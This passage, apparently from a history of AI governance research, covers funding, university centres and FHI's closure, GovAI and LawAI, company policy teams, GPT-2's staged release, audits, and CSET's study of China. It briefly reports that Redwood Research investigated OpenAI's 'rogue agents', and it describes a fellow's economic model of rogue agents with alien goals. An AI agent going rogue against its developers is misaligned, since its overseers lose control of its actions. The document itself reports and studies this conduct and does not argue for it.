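Some of that money may come from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, and has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". It planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its areas in 2026, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It had paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024. The resilience programme covers safer models, protection for young users and defences against biological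 threats, so it is unclear how much of its money will go to research into laws or institutions.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledges at about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, assumed Anthropic would go public at its February valuation of $380 billion. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the wider funding boom at $40 billion a year and similarly tied it to two stock-market listings.

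Stan reported that Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's rogue agents that summer, was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If the listings go well, the next grants to groups like it could come from people who made their fortunes at the companies under investigation. Critics object to that possibility and to how few donors the field has.

### Why the totals disagree

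No reliable figure exists for total spending on AI governance. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in grants on AI risk by 2023. One person who compiled public records, finishing in mid-2026, got about $305 million by adding up the funder's annual totals and about $177 million by adding up individual grants. None of these totals cleanly separates governance from technical work.

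Much of the disagreement comes from how grants are classified. Muehlhauser estimated roughly how much of each grant on his list supported governance, and put 22 of the 37 above 90%. He put the grant to OpenAI between 35% and 90%, so by his labels between $10.5 million and $27 million of it could count as governance funding. He put the general grants to FHI below 35%. If that applies to the £13.3 million, less than £4.7 million of it went to governance.

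Labels also change over time, so three different figures for Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding could all be accurate. Its grants database shows about $28 million for technical safety. The funder itself gave a figure of about $50 million, and later reported $168 million for a portfolio that also included security and field-building.

Annual totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. Counting by award date puts $55 million for CSET in 2019 and nothing in 2020, while spreading the same grant evenly gives $11 million a year. The August 2021 award adds about $13 million a year if it is also spread evenly, so CSET's 2022 income from these two grants could be counted as either zero or about $24 million.

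Regranting can cause the same money to be counted twice. Musk gave $10 million and Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million, about $11 million in total, and the Future of Life Institute awarded $7 million of it in grants. Someone adding up all three announcements from 2015 could get about $18 million. This problem has grown as large funders give to smaller ones that make their own grants.

The 2026 compilation shows why such figures need checking against individual grants. In its series, governance funding rises from $0.4 million in 2018 to $3.6 million in 2021 and $18.4 million in 2023, an apparent 46-fold increase in five years. But CSET alone received awards of nearly $47 million in 2021, thirteen times the compilation's figure for that year. CSET's founding grant is also missing, and adding it would make 2019 a bigger year than 2023. Governance funding probably did grow after ChatGPT, but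 from a much higher level than the series suggests.

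## University centres and their disciplines, 2012 to 2026

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) never spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy gave it in 2018. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which had little capacity to handle new appointments and later stopped the institute from hiring, as Sandberg recounts. A university gives a research centre its name and access to its students, but it also influences whom the centre employs and which work earns promotion. Many of the centres that studied AI governance grew out of one discipline, and that discipline affected which questions they asked.

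### What each discipline studied

Philosophers at FHI, which opened in 2005, often worked on problems they could reason about before anyone had data. One example is the "unilateralist's curse", which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016. Suppose several labs have each discovered the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each lab has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If n labs decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

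1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is 10% for one lab, 41% for five and 65% for ten. All the labs may be fairly careful, and with ten of them the method will probably still get out. Bostrom and his co-authors argued for a principle of conformity, under which a lab gives weight to what the others have decided. Real labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their mistakes would overlap and the true chance would be lower than the formula gives.

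The same faculty opened a second AI centre, the Institute for Ethics in AI, in 2021 with a gift from the financier Stephen Schwarzman. Its *About the Institute* mentions face recognition and voter profiling as examples of ethical problems, and describes work with governments and companies on how to regulate AI. These concerns are much closer to AI Now's than to Bostrom's.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012. Its first executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been FHI's administrator, and both institutes studied threats to humanity's survival. Some of the Cambridge centre's best-known work is about practical ways to check on AI developers. In 2021 Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and colleagues proposed several in *Science*, including outside audits and a system for sharing reports of accidents, so that people wouldn't have to rely on a company's own claims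 about its safety.

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, founded in 2016, brought in more of the humanities. Its director, Stephen Cave, and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper warning against describing AI development as a race.

Law schools came to AI from older subjects. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center began in the 1990s with internet law. In 2020 its researchers compared 36 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and other groups, and found that they had largely converged on eight themes, such as privacy and accountability. At UCLA, Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental law, led a project on AI from about 2017. He was most interested in effects larger than the disputes of the day but well short of superintelligence, a middle range that both Dafoe and his critics had tended to skip.

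Social scientists at AI Now, which began at New York University in 2017, studied the agencies and employers that used AI, while computer scientists were better placed to test or measure the systems. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, founded in 2019, publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on research, investment and laws. At Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan showed that a common data-handling error had inflated the results of machine-learning studies in 17 scientific fields. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016, does mostly technical work. Its researchers try to design systems that stay uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour.

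The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is newer and closer to government. Its director, Robert Trager, co-wrote two of the race models. He worked with GovAI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on a survey about the thresholds at which an AI system's risks become unacceptable. According to GovAI, the experts surveyed generally agreed that several parties should set such thresholds together. The Oxford Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding, was always interested in how research might change policy.

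### Publication and careers

Two annual conferences held their first meetings in February 2018. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) attracts philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The other, now called FAccT, focuses on fairness, accountability and transparency. At its first meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Both conferences use peer review, and they gave researchers somewhere to publish work that was too political for a machine-learning conference and too technical for a political science journal.

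Much of the field's work appeared outside peer-reviewed venues. Of the 31 publications GovAI listed for 2021, 13 were in journals or conference proceedings, including three at AIES, and two were academic books or chapters. The other 16 were preprints, working papers and reports, which don't require peer review. Some preprints later appear in journals, so the share that eventually passed peer review is probably higher than the list shows.

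Law professors publish under a different system again. Students edit most American law reviews, choosing the articles and checking the footnotes. They are often very thorough about whether a source supports a sentence, but few could judge whether a claim about how AI agents work is right.

A report published without peer review may still have had critical readers. In 2025, Luca Righetti of GovAI estimated how much AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. Under his assumptions about what AI would enable, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which he equated to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the report and gave similar median estimates, though all the forecasts were highly uncertain. Many journal articles get less scrutiny. But an institute that publishes its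 own reports can overrule its reviewers, and readers can't tell how often that happens.

Peer review also has a drawback, because it affects which questions researchers ask. In its first years FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and it produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that some of this work was done to satisfy grants and had little to do with the institute's purpose. Once private donors were paying, researchers could follow their own priorities and had less need to convince anyone outside their circle.

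For junior researchers, the larger problem was that these jobs rarely led to a permanent post. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg defended the short contracts because they let the institute take chances on unusual people at a university where it is almost impossible to dismiss anyone. He also thought they selected for people who loved the work over careerists, though they must also have selected for people who could afford the insecurity.

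A researcher who leaves a post at one of these centres with only institute reports and a popular blog has little that a university department can count towards tenure. Jeffrey Ding, one of GovAI's early researchers, published in *Security Studies* and *Asia Policy* while also writing preprints, and is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University. Many others went to companies, governments and think tanks, where it did not matter where they had published. The field therefore lost some of the people who might have trained doctoral students, although it gained useful readers in those organisations.

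### How FHI closed

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, most of whom weren't philosophers. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough describes the institute as larger than the faculty it belonged to. He interviewed many former staff, and his account is still the fullest available, though he wrote it for a magazine that receives money from FHI's largest donor.

In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, with occasional exceptions after negotiation. The institute was already struggling with university procedures. It took 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic a donor offered to pay for a larger version of FHI's COVID-19 forecasting project, which would have warned countries about a possible second wave. The money was partly for outside software engineers, and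 the university found it too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened.

GovAI left Oxford in 2021. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* says that DeepMind had offered Allan Dafoe a senior job, that Oxford wouldn't let him hold both posts, and that the centre's status at the university depended on his. Sandberg instead writes that GovAI left to escape the faculty's restrictions. Both explanations are probably true. GovAI's announcement also mentioned lower administrative costs, and its leaders had considered setting up a non-profit before the offer came. Some of them still needed the university's approval to take part, so they had good reason to be tactful in the announcement.

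That August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. A critic had found the email and was about to make it public. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. By then his colleagues had been unable to speak to their director for months.

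They looked for ways to save the institute, such as appointing a separate chief executive, joining a college or moving to the physics department, but none worked. The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. One researcher learned of the decision in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Bostrom called FHI's closure "death by bureaucracy", the Oxford Times reported. The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered his detailed questions with a general statement about reviewing how it organises research. A spokesperson quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. According to Bostrom, the reason was that Oxford lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and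 the email had nothing to do with it. The university hasn't contradicted him.

People who worked at FHI have described some of the faculty's complaints. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. They once forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a guest, and the faculty had to pay the bill. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and Sandberg conceded that it had put too little effort into university politics. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, thought the deeper problem was that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world.

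The most likely cause of FHI's decline is that a fast-growing institute with its own money and little patience for rules belonged to a small department responsible for enforcing them. Hostility to the subject can't be the whole explanation, because the faculty opened its Institute for Ethics in AI during the freeze, and the Global Priorities Institute, which shared many of FHI's concerns but did more conventional academic work, outlasted FHI. The 1996 email can't have started the decline, since it became public more than two years after the freeze began, though it may have driven away allies when FHI most needed them. None of this explains why Oxford closed FHI when it could have moved it. Former staff suspect that the faculty blocked the transfer to physics, but they have offered no public proof.

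### Growth outside the university

After leaving Oxford, GovAI had more freedom to hire, raise money and start programmes. At first the Centre for Effective Altruism sponsored it and handled much of its administration, which is probably why GovAI calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organisation.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) developed mostly outside universities, though its founder, Christoph Winter, now teaches law at Cambridge. The institute traces its beginnings to discussions in 2019. The table compares GovAI's figures for 2025 with those in LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

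| | GovAI | LawAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of 2025 | About 30 | 20 |
| Staff at the end of 2025 | 40 | 28 |
| Fellowship applications, 2024 | 9,700 | 638 |
| Fellowship applications, 2025 | 18,000 | 6,089 |
| Spending, 2025 | $11.9 million | $5.1 million |

GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ran its first fellowship in Washington that October. It hosted 81 fellows for three months each according to the main text of its report, or 74 according to its director's introduction. It received well over 200 applications for each place. Another 15 researchers held one-year visiting posts. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing.

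LawAI's figures don't entirely agree either. It reports 4,971 applications for its summer fellowship alone, 6.8 times as many as the year before. That implies about 730 applications in 2024, but LawAI reports only 638 for all its fellowships that year. The growth was clearly large, but some of it may reflect how easy it is to apply, or how worried law students are about AI.

LawAI's most distinctive idea is "law-following AI". Developers would design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to refuse illegal orders and methods, and the law would require this in some settings. An agent told to win a contract would not bribe an official even if its owner asked it to. In a later paper, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the idea to treaties. If two states built their agents to obey an agreement, each might have more reason to trust the other's promise, although each would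 also need to know that the other hadn't secretly removed the restriction.

Henry Thompson, an economist on LawAI's 2025 fellowship, modelled the behaviour of rogue agents. In his model, budgets and the threat of government sanctions can make an agent with alien goals behave normally, much as they restrain a selfish person. This presumably would not hold for an agent strong enough to ignore the sanctions.

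LawAI and GovAI are only partly independent of universities. LawAI held its 2025 workshop on law-following AI at Cambridge, with support from the Leverhulme Centre (LawAI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*), and is publishing a commentary on European AI law with the university. Trager sits on LawAI's board. GovAI's board includes Ding, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Toby Ord, who gave the eulogy when FHI's staff met to mark its end and now works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

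## Policy research teams inside AI companies, 2016 to 2026

Allan Dafoe left Oxford for DeepMind, where he led the Long-term Strategy and Governance Team while he was also president of GovAI. In a job advertisement, DeepMind described the team's purpose as helping the company and the world prepare for a future with advanced AI. That description would also fit GovAI, but DeepMind builds AI systems, and its owner, Google, sells them.

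### Why companies hired policy researchers

The large technology companies began with a joint body, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced in September 2016. It was a non-profit where they and others would discuss AI's effects and agree on good practice. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, the DeepMind co-founder Suleyman (2016) argued that AI would do good only if public engagement and ethical discussion accompanied the technical work. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported that the founders said they wouldn't use the partnership for lobbying, at least for the moment. Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* noted that they meant it to be "fiercely independent", though they were funding it with an undisclosed sum. The digital-rights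 group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that the partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes.

DeepMind set up a research unit, Ethics & Society, in October 2017. Its heads, Legassick and Harding, wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017) that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) connected the launch to criticism of the company's improper use of health data. It also reported that the unit had eight staff and hoped to triple that number in a year.

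DeepMind's ethics unit promised to publish all its research in full, and its six outside fellows, including Nick Bostrom, signed no non-disclosure agreements, according to Telecompaper's *Google's DeepMind starts new, open, ethics unit* (2017). DeepMind had been much less open about the ethics board that Google promised when it bought the company in 2014. The board first met in early 2016, and Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) reported that its members and the subjects they discussed were still unknown.

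AI companies had reasons besides public relations to set up policy teams. DeepMind's founders had known people who feared advanced AI since the company's early days. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced two of the founders to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. OpenAI's leaders also had a practical use for policy staff, since lawmakers were starting to ask about AI. In April 2018, its policy director, Jack Clark, testified to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives about ethics, jobs, and the need to measure and forecast AI progress (Clark 2018). OpenAI published one such measurement, "AI and Compute", the next month.

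Researchers moved between these teams and FHI. Miles Brundage, who was first author on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, left FHI for OpenAI's policy team. Jade Leung, who had helped run GovAI, followed him. Cullen O'Keefe worked with GovAI on the windfall clause, then joined OpenAI and later the Institute for Law & AI. Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell left OpenAI for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021.

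Jack Clark ran Anthropic's early policy work. In 2021 he and Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure and monitor AI systems. The next year Anthropic researchers pointed out that developers could predict fairly well how a model's overall performance would improve with size, but not which specific abilities it would gain. Regulators therefore might not be able to rely on companies to announce dangerous abilities, because the companies might not know about them either.

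### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. In the Charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

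In the 2013 race model, this amounts to merging two teams, which usually makes a race safer. But OpenAI itself would judge whether its rival was value-aligned and how close it was to winning. A company that had spent billions on the race would have strong reasons to find fault with the leader.

Altman (2026) left the promise out of the five principles he published that April in *Our principles*. He wrote instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. He also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but didn't explain why he had omitted the earlier promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, when the company based its public policy agenda on the new principles (OpenAI, 2026).

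### GPT-2 as an experiment in publication

OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less of its research. It acted on this ten months later, in February 2019, when it released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in realistic paragraphs. It feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, spam and abuse. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

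The other sizes followed over nine months. Size here means the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. The scores come from a Cornell University survey in which people rated how credible they found each model's text.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
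| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Four outside partners studied the GPT-2 models while OpenAI held back the largest. Besides the Cornell survey, researchers at the University of Oregon designed tests for bias, and a team at the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect text from versions of GPT-2 retrained on a specialised subject. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could then produce propaganda for each ideology.

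In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. It said such results made it more cautious. In November, OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the largest. That makes sense if the 774-million-parameter version is already public, because an attacker without the largest model could use that one instead. But a developer who compares each model only with the previous one can approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The credibility score rose by 0.19 at the last step and by 0.84 over the last two.

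OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. A detector that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. If 1,000 of 100,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 950 of them but also flags 4,950 genuine posts, so only 16% of the flagged posts are machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that share rises to 91%.

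*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the GPT-2 release, received its final revision that November. The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no code, instructions or actual cases, though it acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. It is also hard to tell from this whether staged release worked, because there was no immediate full release of GPT-2 to compare it with. The delay may have prevented misuse, or few people may have wanted to misuse a model whose text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs.

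Many machine-learning researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and Caltech accused the company of spreading fear and making its results impossible to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon thought the model was a modest advance that had set off a media panic. Rowan Zellers and colleagues, who built a similar system called Grover, argued that withholding a strong model could also hinder people trying to detect its output, because they had found that the best detector of Grover's fake news was Grover itself.

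Others doubted that withholding a model could work at all. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It took some comfort that nobody had released a full-size copy, but two days later two recent graduates of Brown University released theirs. OpenAI could reply that its example had changed some developers' behaviour, since Hugging Face and the Grover team had chosen to stage their own releases. It went ahead with the final stage of its release partly to give later developers a complete test case.

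Staged release depends on keeping the material held back for later stages secret. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022, when it let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model's weights (the learned parameters, which let anyone run it). Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, partly so that researchers can publish unflattering findings without fear of losing access.

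Altman wrote in 2026 that the worry about GPT-2 was obviously misplaced in retrospect, but that it led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", its practice of releasing successive systems so that society can adjust. The critics were probably right about GPT-2, but their argument was weaker if they meant that no model would ever justify the same caution. OpenAI now limits access to some of its models' abilities.

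### Mechanisms for checking a developer's claims

During the GPT-2 release, outsiders mostly had to take OpenAI's word for what its larger models could do. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) looked for ways to reduce this kind of reliance on companies. The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019 and has nearly 60 authors from 30 organisations. Ten listed OpenAI as an affiliation, five listed Google and five listed FHI, which makes it as much a company publication as an academic one.

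More than 80 organisations had already published AI principles when "Toward Trustworthy AI Development" appeared in 2020, but principles are hard to check. The paper called for "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them, and recommended ten mechanisms in three groups.

The institutional mechanisms affect people's incentives. Outside auditors would check developers' claims, and "red teams" would attack a system to find its weaknesses before criminals did. Developers would pay bounties to members of the public who found bias or safety problems, as software companies already do for security flaws. They would also share reports of accidents, perhaps anonymously, since others can learn from a report that embarrasses the company making it.

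The software mechanisms would make individual systems easier to examine. Audit trails would record how developers built and used a system, so an investigator could trace the cause of a crash. Interpretability research would help auditors see why a model gave a particular answer. Privacy-preserving methods would let developers train models while exposing less personal data.

The hardware mechanisms include security features in AI chips, which could support promises about privacy. Measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses would let people compare claims about computing power. Public funding for computing would let academics test results that only companies could otherwise afford to reproduce.

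### How an outside audit works

Suppose a company says that its software for reading chest scans misses tumours no more often in women than in men. An audit along the lines the report describes would go roughly as follows:

1. The company states its claim precisely. "Our software is fair" wouldn't be enough.
2. An independent auditor gets secure access to the model, the test records and other material that the company has good reason not to publish.
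3. The auditor works out what argument would support the claim and what evidence that argument needs. Here it would need error rates for each sex, from a large number of patients whose scans the company hadn't used in training.
4. The auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the claim is accurate, or whether the system meets a separate standard.
5. The auditor publishes some or all of the findings, so that hospitals and regulators can act on them.

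Someone also has to check the auditors. In finance, firms prefer auditors with good reputations, which gives auditors a reason to be honest. Brundage and colleagues also considered licensing auditors, but doubted that one licence could cover a field as varied as AI. They were unsure who should pay for audits. One possibility was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the required level of safety and private regulators compete to design the oversight that achieves it. Given these doubts, they recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund audits.

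In 2026 Illinois adopted a law requiring annual audits, and California adopted one creating a registry of auditors. The laws address different gaps in the 2020 report. The report left open how auditing could start to sustain itself financially, and an annual requirement probably helps by giving auditors regular work. A registry lets developers and the public see who the auditors are, and is probably easier to set up than full licensing.

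Auditing was standard in finance and aviation long before 2020. A legislator who had never heard of the report could easily have thought of applying it to AI, so the report should not be credited with either law.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 could see a new model before anyone outside the company had heard of it, while an annual auditor mainly sees what a company did in the past year. But the pledges are voluntary, and a company that grants access can presumably withdraw it. The evaluators could therefore face the same pressure that the staged release board was meant to remove.

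### When researchers and employers disagreed

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside advisory council on AI ethics that included Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration, and one member declined to serve. Google dissolved the council little more than a week after announcing it, saying that it couldn't function as intended and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. The case shows how little protection such a body has when the company can abolish it at will. It is poor evidence that Google suppressed criticism, because the council never had the chance to give unwelcome advice.

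Timnit Gebru's departure is much stronger evidence. She led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, and in 2020 they and others, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of large language models. It covered the models' energy use, the prejudices in their training data, and how easily people mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She set out conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. In December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, though Gebru says Google fired her.

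Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before its deadline, although the company asked for two weeks. He also said that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Other Google researchers answered that reviewers normally looked for trade secrets and rarely judged a paper's scholarship. About 2,700 employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised for the distrust the episode had caused and promised to review what had happened. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

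Even if Dean's account is entirely accurate, Google's managers decided whether criticism of a technology the company used was good enough to publish under its name. The paper passed peer review and appeared at the FAccT conference in March 2021, so Google didn't keep it from the public. But other employees probably learned that writing such a paper could put their jobs at risk.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended more amicably. Brundage led it and advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for very capable AI. When he resigned in October 2024, he wrote that neither the world nor any leading developer, including OpenAI, was ready. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and spread the other members around the company.

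Brundage thought some limits on what employees publish were reasonable, but he said OpenAI's, which he had helped write, had become too restrictive for him. He also wanted to be less biased and to be seen that way. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to leave and that he might have more influence from outside. It offered him money, computing credits and early access to its models, but he hesitated to accept because doing so might reduce his independence. In January 2026 he launched a non-profit institute to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies.

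## CSET and the study of China's AI, 2017 to 2026

In the 2013 race model, a leader that knows its rivals' strength can be more careful the further ahead it is. Researchers in America and Europe found this reasoning hard to apply to China because most of the evidence was in Chinese.

### The 2017 plan in English

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released a plan for developing AI up to 2030. Less than two weeks later, four specialists published a complete English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). DigiChina was then a project of the think tank New America and is now at Stanford. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute soon reposted the translation in its *In Their Own Words*.

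The State Council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. It wanted the core AI industry to produce more than 150 billion yuan a year by 2020 and more than 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030.

The 2030 goal got most of the attention, but the full translation also shows officials admitting that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. They promised the first AI laws and safety assessments by 2025.

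China's AI push also began before the plan. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Paul Triolo was one of the plan's four translators.

### Ding's index

Jeffrey Ding, then at GovAI, made the same point at greater length in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), which set out to correct four beliefs: that China's AI strategy began with the 2017 plan, that the central government ran all of it, that China was winning, and that nobody in China discussed ethics or safety. He countered the first by noting that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out, and the second by describing ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments that all pursued their own interests.

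His evidence on safety was more mixed. Researchers at the technology company Tencent had co-written a book that called for strong regulation of AI. But only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar meeting worked at a Chinese institution. That may reflect who was invited more than a lack of Chinese interest.

Ding built an index from four drivers of AI development to test whether China was winning. For each driver, he averaged measures of a country's share of the world total, and then he averaged the four results.

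| Driver | Measures | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment in them; funding for start-ups | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

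Ding weighted the drivers equally because experts disagreed about which mattered most. Qi Lu, a senior executive at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that data would decide the outcome, which would favour China. Ding replied that data would have to count more than four times as much as each other driver for the two countries to tie. His own figures put the requirement a little higher. If data has weight w and the other drivers have weight 1, the scores are equal when

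20w + 48.5 = 5.5w + 124.6,

which gives w ≈ 5.2.

Some of the measures were weak. Ding counted phone users because he couldn't find the American share of the world's data, but the number of phones is a poor guide to what companies can learn from them. Other figures varied by year or source. China's share of start-up funding rose from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, and using the 2016 figure would lower its score from 17 to 14. Two estimates of China's share of AI investment were 6.6% and 33%. Ding used the lower one, and the higher one would have raised China's score to 19. None of these changes would erase the American lead, but they show that the exact scores mean little. Ding called the index a first estimate.

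Many reporters were less careful. Axios' headline, *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018), presented an index of inputs as a measure of quality, although Ding hadn't measured how well any Chinese system worked. Ding told Axios that some of the rhetoric about China's advances was "overblown". GovAI counted dozens of outlets that cited the report.

Ding also started ChinAI, a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI. Translations like these can show where Chinese writers disagree, while government plans show what officials want. His report had already described one such disagreement at a 2017 seminar, where the dean of Tsinghua University's law school warned against worrying too much about AI and another legal scholar wanted to address its problems early. The Carnegie Endowment and MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, later worked on Chinese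 AI regulation, where the official text matters more because companies must obey it.

### A think tank built for officials

When the Center for Security and Emerging Technology opened in early 2019, its founding director, Jason Matheny, told Georgetown University that demand for policy analysis of AI "has grown much faster than the supply". He thought technologists often missed the details of policy and policymakers often missed the details of technology.

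He hired people who could work on both problems. Open Philanthropy listed them in its account of the founding grant. Dewey Murdick, who had been a senior data analyst at the Department of Homeland Security, ran the data team. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material. Helen Toner had recently lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate.

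CSET could therefore find and translate Chinese documents, and count what was in thousands of them at once. Its translations are useful even to people who distrust its conclusions. For example, CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* links to an archived copy of the Chinese text, so readers can still check the translation if the original disappears. Its reports open with a summary of the findings, often followed by recommendations, so officials with little time can read only that part.

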